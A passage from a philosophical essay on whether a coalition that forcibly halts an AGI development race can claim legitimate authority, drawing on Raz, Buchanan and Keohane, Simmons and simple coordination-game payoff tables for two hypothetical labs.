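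Those who stop a holdout by force would need a justification, and the natural one is the defence of others. Someone who sees a man about to start a fire in a block of flats may stop him without holding any office. On the usual view, the threat must be serious, gentler means must be insufficient, and the force must be proportionate to the danger. This justification still requires a claim about how dangerous AGI is, but it does not require the holdout to have reasons to stop that it denies having, or even to be at fault.

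Defence justifies less than authority would. It allows the coalition to stop a training run that is likely to cause a disaster, but not a harmless run slightly above the limit. It also doesn't oblige the holdout to admit inspectors for the next ten years merely because the coalition says so, although continued secrecy might be evidence of a continuing threat.

Proportion is hard to judge when the probability is small and the harm enormous. Few accounts of defence would let the coalition bomb a city to stop one training run, since nearly everyone in the city would be innocent. Yet a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and counting expected deaths alone could justify the bombing. If the holdout is a state, much of the harm from even milder measures will fall on its citizens, including those who never wanted to race. Scherz reports the Kantian worry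 that forcing a state into an international body may damage the legal order that protects its people's freedom. Cutting the power to a data centre for a week does much less of this damage than overthrowing a government.

The other fourteen parties would still have a coordination problem. If they all have good reason to stop the holdout, several might strike at once, or each might wait for another to act. Somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, who will act and when to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when the United Nations Security Council authorises force, it lifts a general prohibition for the states concerned but does not order them to fight. The coalition could give its members the same kind of permission. They would have reason to accept the coalition's decision on whether to use that permission, even if the holdout had no duty to obey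 the coalition.

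## Does the actor offer a solution or only impose one?

If the coalition can switch off a holdout's data centre without having authority over the holdout, it might also be able to end the whole race without having authority over the companies. It could buy every advanced chip made in the next five years, so that the companies run out of hardware. It could warn that it will cut the power to any site that does a training run above a certain size. Or it could announce a limit and tell the companies to keep to it whether or not anyone is watching.

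The coalition claims authority only when it tells the companies to keep to a limit. A company without chips has nothing to obey, and a warning doesn't bind anyone at a site the coalition can't find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports David Enoch's account, on which an authority must intend to give people a reason, let them know that it intends this, and intend the reason to depend on their recognising the intention. Buying up chips requires no communication, and would work best if nobody noticed until the supply was gone.

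The coalition in the running example did several of these things at once. It cut the power to one site, threatened the others and issued an order. Its attitude to a forbidden run that it discovers a year late would show whether it claims authority. If it does, it will hold that the company broke a duty on the day of the run, whereas if it relied only on threats, it has just failed to catch someone.

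### Government without authority

Raz thinks a government could do a great deal of good, and do it justly, without anyone owing it obedience. He says he would feel insulted if someone suggested that he refrains from murder out of a duty to obey the law. The apparent paradox is that the more just a law is, the more reason people have to do what it requires, and the less reason they have to do it out of obedience. Raz thinks the paradox is overstated, because some laws, like the barbecue ban, create duties that nobody had before. But it applies well to a ban on reckless training runs. A company should refrain from those runs because they endanger millions of people, not just because the coalition told it to.

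Governments also change people's surroundings. They build roads and dig canals, and some pursue racial equality by awarding contracts only to equal-opportunity employers. Buying up the world's chips would be an extreme version of the same method. Raz warns that the usual checks on government developed to control lawmaking and administration, and are poorly suited to controlling economic power. A company can appeal against a limit on training runs, but it has nothing to appeal against if someone has simply bought all the chips. An actor that avoids claiming authority may therefore be harder to hold to account than one that claims it.

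Raz grants that a body with no authority even over its own staff, who would all work under contract, may be more like a corporation performing a social service than like a government. The coalition could accept that description, since a corporation could cut off the power just as well.

Threats can also reassure, because, as in the earlier model, a penalty that stops Northlab gives Southlab reason to halt too, even at a site the coalition cannot find. The coalition can therefore, without claiming any authority, create the reason that the argument from coordination depends on. Anyone defending that argument has to find another purpose for a directive, most likely to settle which of the possible halts the parties adopt.

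### Four halts and two companies

Suppose Northlab and Southlab now agree about the danger and both want a halt. Northlab has larger data centres, while Southlab has better algorithms. A cap on computing power would suit Southlab, and a joint project housed in Northlab's buildings would suit Northlab. The values below are invented and use the scale of the earlier model, where a general race is worth 18 to each lab.

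| Halt | Worth to Northlab | Worth to Southlab |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for everyone | 50 | 50 |
| Cap on computing power | 40 | 65 |
| Joint project | 60 | 45 |
| Northlab as the only permitted developer | 75 | 25 |

Both companies prefer any of these halts to the race, even Southlab if Northlab becomes the only permitted developer. But they rank the halts differently. A pause gives both companies equal payoffs, but this may not set it apart, because every halt in the table except the monopoly can be described as equal in some way. A pause gives everyone the same time off, a cap gives everyone the same computing power, and a joint project could give everyone the same number of board seats.

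Now suppose the companies are choosing only between the cap and the joint project, and neither can race unnoticed. If they back different schemes, neither scheme starts and the race continues. Northlab's payoff is listed first.

| | Southlab backs the cap | Southlab backs the joint project |
|---|---|---|
| Northlab backs the cap | 40, 65 | 18, 18 |
| Northlab backs the joint project | 18, 18 | 60, 45 |

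This is the problem of the two cafés, with more at stake. Both schemes are stable once chosen, and each is worth 105 to the two companies together, so the coalition cannot defend its choice by saying that the chosen scheme produces more overall. If the coalition orders the cap, it settles which scheme the companies will follow and also gives Southlab 20 that would otherwise have gone to Northlab.

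The order works only if the companies expect each other to follow it. Northlab does best to back the cap if it thinks Southlab is at least 66% likely to do so. Southlab, which likes the cap, needs to be only about 36% confident that Northlab will back it. But Northlab could announce that it would accept only the joint project, and Southlab would then do better to give in if it thought Northlab was more than 64% likely to mean it. A conspicuous order may therefore not be salient in the required sense, because a party that dislikes it may be able to make another solution just as conspicuous.

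Northlab's announcement would be less believable if both companies thought the coalition was entitled to choose. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) give legitimacy a similar role in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. They observe that once a country has a rule of the road, no question of legitimacy arises, because people have little reason to care which side the rule selects. With bodies like the World Trade Organization (WTO), by contrast, everyone may agree that any of several institutions would be better than none but prefer different ones. States must therefore coordinate their support for an institution before it can coordinate what they do, which Buchanan and Keohane call a higher-order coordination problem. They think people can solve it by appealing to shared moral reasons, provided nobody insists on the institution that is best by their own standards.

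Moral reasons matter here because a halt can be better than the race and still be grossly unfair. Suppose the coalition names its own laboratory as the only permitted developer, and this is worth 25 to each company. Both would do better than in a race worth 18, so the order seems to satisfy the normal justification thesis. Raz's dependence thesis gives a reason to reject it, since the coalition has not based its choice on the companies' reasons. But under the argument from coordination alone, the coalition could keep nearly all the gains of the halt.

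### When a coordinating body deserves support

Buchanan and Keohane propose a standard for deciding which institutions to support. They reject the view that the consent of states is enough, because many states are tyrannies with no legitimacy to pass on, and weak states often cannot afford to refuse. They also reject the demand for global democracy, because the world lacks the institutions and the shared public debate that it would need. Instead they look for a body with these features:

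- Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it.
- It does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights.
- It provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would provide significantly greater ones without excessive costs of changing over.
- Its conduct does not depart grossly from its own procedures and goals.
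- It gives outsiders the information they need to judge it, and lets them challenge the terms on which it answers for its conduct.

On the Friday of the order, the coalition can make a good case only for the benefit it provides. It has not asked other democracies for their consent, and it has no record from which others could judge its integrity. An objection from one democracy would not be decisive, though. Buchanan and Keohane say that a body set up to restrain unjust wars does not lose its legitimacy because a democracy waging such a war opposes it. A democracy with a reckless AGI project would be in a similar position.

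They also make an exception for emergencies. A body that fails one or two of their substantive tests may still be legitimate if no alternative is feasible, if doing without it would be bad enough, and if there is reason to think it has the means and the will to correct the fault. The coalition might meet the first two conditions during a dangerous race, but it can meet the third only by what it does later, for instance by opening its membership or compensating the company whose power it cut.

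Secrecy is likely to be the hardest fault to correct. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to someone selling a used car who will not let a mechanic look at it, so buyers may reasonably assume the worst. But the coalition has reason to keep secret how close each company is to AGI. It could publish its reasons and each company's compliance, and let independent examiners see the rest. The choice of examiners also matters. Buchanan and Keohane say the World Bank has long been accountable, but to its largest donors. The coalition would have the same fault if it reported only to its own members.

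Even if the coalition fully met Buchanan and Keohane's standard, that would establish less than it claims. They wrote about bodies that generally do not wield coercive power, and they rejected the stronger standards used for states partly for that reason. The coalition, however, can black out a data centre. Their conception of the right to rule also allows that people may have reasons only to refrain from interfering with others' compliance, whereas legitimate authority in the sense at issue here includes the power to impose duties to comply.

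### The race to end the race

If authority belongs to whoever can end the race, as Finnis's rule about effectiveness suggests, every developer has a new reason to be first. In the earlier assurance game, a developer that values a safe win at 100 and a joint halt at 50 stops if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to stop. Suppose the winner also gets to choose which kind of halt everyone adopts, and that this adds 20 to the value of winning, the difference in value between the cap and the joint project for either company. The developer then needs to be about 87% confident that its rival will stop. If the power to choose adds more than 25, the developer will race even against a rival that is certain to halt.

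Nobody has authority to settle this contest, because according to the argument nobody has authority over the race until someone has ended it. The argument is meant to show how the race can end, but it gives the racers another reason to compete, which is the authority that comes with ending it.

A defender can reply that the argument is about the actor's authority after it succeeds and does not justify the attempt. A driver who causes a pile-up on a mountain road may be the only person there who can direct traffic around it. Other drivers should follow his signals until the police arrive, but this does not excuse the crash. Similarly, the coalition might have authority over the halt once it is in place, even if it was wrong to impose it.

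The reply is logically sound, but it does not remove the incentive, because developers can foresee during the race how people will judge the winner afterwards. Most of the incentive probably comes from the power itself, which a ruthless developer would want whether or not any right came with it. The argument is more likely to influence conscientious developers, who may tell themselves that they must race so that somebody responsible can end the race and govern what follows. If several of them reason this way, each increases the danger despite meaning well.

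One could remove the moral part of the prize by denying authority to anyone who gained the position wrongly. The philosopher A. John Simmons imagines a state that annexes its neighbour's territory by force and then governs it justly. In his view, governing justly does not give the new ruler the right to rule, since the inhabitants never consented. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who justify the state by its functions reply that real annexations involve injustice and disorder, which may explain why the case troubles us. But if the coalition were denied all authority because of its past, there might be nobody able to maintain the halt, and the race could resume.

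It would be better to let the driver direct the traffic until the police come. The coalition could hold the companies to a temporary pause while leaving the choice between the cap and the joint project to a body in which both have a say. Winning the race would then no longer bring the extra 20. But developers would have to believe that the winner would hand over the choice, and on Thursday nobody could make it do so.

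Two coalitions might also become able to stop the race at about the same time, with one ordering the cap and the other the joint project. Simmons's argument about Amnesty International applies here. He says it cannot demand dues from people who never joined, even if paying would advance human rights, because they could support other good organisations instead. Defenders of the state reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people need one set of rules on property and contract, so the body that supplies those rules is not merely one good cause among others. That reply would support a single coalition, but it would not settle which of two coalitions the companies should follow. Neither coalition would have solved the problem while the companies waited to see which one others chose.

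### Halts that need no single actor

The two companies could choose between the cap and the joint project by tossing a coin. The toss would have an expected value of 50 for Northlab and 55 for Southlab, far more than the 18 that each gets from the race. The loser would then have reason to go along with the chosen scheme because the winner would be backing it. This would settle the choice without the coin having authority over either company, but the companies would first have to agree to use it and decide which two schemes to include.

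A treaty can do that, and can also specify who revises the cap and what happens to a state that breaks it. Its weakness is that it takes time to negotiate. If the race carries a 5% chance of disaster each year and negotiations take three years, the chance of disaster before anyone signs is about 14%.

The coalition could speed up the talks with threats, but states that signed under threat might be less bound by the agreement. Raz took an oath during his national military service because refusing would have meant a court martial, and he doubts that it ever bound him. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that combatants who lay down their arms in return for their safety do seem bound by their promise, even though the alternative was terrible. A state that signs because it fears AGI looks more like someone who buys insurance than like Raz, but one that signs because the coalition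 would otherwise black out its capital is harder to distinguish from him.

If distrust is the only obstacle, a verification body may be enough, and it needs no right to command. But it would not help the companies choose between the cap and the joint project, because both schemes would still be stable even if an inspector told Northlab exactly what Southlab was doing.

Mutual commitments can fail for the same reason. Northlab and Southlab might both sincerely promise to stop, Northlab if everyone accepts the joint project and Southlab if everyone accepts a cap. Neither condition would be met, and each lab could blame the other for the continuing race. The company pauses of 2026 never reached the stage of conflicting offers, because none of them proposed a specific halt for rivals to match.

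Suppose, though, that a treaty with good inspectors would work as well as the coalition's order. If the treaty were already in force, the companies would gain nothing from the coalition, and the normal justification thesis would give the coalition no authority over them. If the treaty is three years away, the coalition does help, because following its order lets the companies conform to their reasons now, and waiting doesn't. But the halt also removes the danger of waiting. Diplomats can negotiate while the training runs are stopped, so the coalition's claim to authority weakens as the treaty becomes achievable.

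Buchanan and Keohane's test is easier for an existing body to pass. An alternative calls that body's legitimacy into question only if the alternative would bring significantly greater benefits, so a treaty that was only as good might not. The coalition would still have to explain why democratic states should keep consenting to it when they could have a body of their own.

The coalition might answer that no alternative was available, even though its own presence was the reason. Crowe notes that other institutions might have provided many of the services that governments provide, but that once a government steps in, it may crowd them out and leave people no feasible alternative to paying an inefficient tax. Similarly, the companies might stop funding independent inspectors once the coalition had its own. If the coalition also forbade them to negotiate with each other, it would make itself indispensable,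 and this would count in its favour if we judged it only by how well the companies could do without it. A defender should therefore ask what the companies could have done if the coalition had left them free to arrange a halt themselves.

### Ten years on

Raz's remark about the river scheme "ten years on" implies that if the cap has become general practice by the tenth year of the halt, the companies comply because of that practice and no longer because of the order that began it. In the two-company example, Northlab has reason to keep to the cap while it is at least 66% confident that Southlab will. If its confidence has settled at 90%, the coalition could dissolve without changing what Northlab ought to do.

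That holds only if neither company can gain by cheating secretly. Somebody also has to keep revising the cap, so the coalition's directives would still matter at each revision, though much less in between.

If the companies had long ignored the cap, Raz would see little point in one of them obeying it, unless obeying protected that company from penalties or stopped others misunderstanding its behaviour. Misunderstanding hardly matters for a farmer on a polluted river. But if a company in the AGI race suddenly ran a huge training job for a harmless purpose, its rival might think it was rushing to build AGI. The old cap could therefore still give the company a reason for restraint, even after the cap had stopped doing much to coordinate the companies.

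The coalition could also gain authority over time by earning people's loyalty. Raz thinks people who identify with a community may come to feel bound by its laws as their own, much as friends come to owe each other loyalty without promising it. If the community deserves this attitude, the obligation is real even where disobedience would harm nobody. A coalition that admitted new members, listened to complaints and kept its own rules for ten years might earn such loyalty from inspectors, scientists and states. But Raz denies that anyone has a duty to feel it, so a company that still saw the coalition as the saboteur of its data centre would not be bound in this way.

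### Owing the coalition only not to undermine it

Until then, the companies might owe the coalition no more than a foreign state owes a decent government. Raz describes that duty as not undermining the government's ability to do good, so the companies would have reason not to bribe inspectors or sabotage monitoring equipment.

A university with a few old processors might owe nothing more than that. A leading developer, though, would have to do most of what the coalition orders just to avoid undermining the halt. A foreign state can usually run its own affairs without weakening its neighbour's government, but a developer that openly exceeds the cap weakens the halt, because its rivals will then doubt that anyone is complying. Refusing to admit inspectors would have much the same effect.

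The remaining difference arises when disobedience leaves the halt intact, as with the secret weather model or a fee the coalition doesn't need. The developer would have a duty to comply if the coalition had authority over these matters, but not if the developer had only to avoid undermining the halt. In the second case, the developer could also weigh the good the coalition does against other considerations, whereas a binding directive would replace some of them.

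This weaker reason depends on whether the coalition is still doing good that interference would put at risk, not on how it gained its power or whether the parties prefer the halt it chose. A state could therefore criticise the coalition, refuse to recognise its authority and negotiate a treaty to replace it without undermining the halt. But if the state persuaded the companies to ignore the cap before the treaty's inspectors were ready, it would endanger the safety the treaty was meant to preserve.
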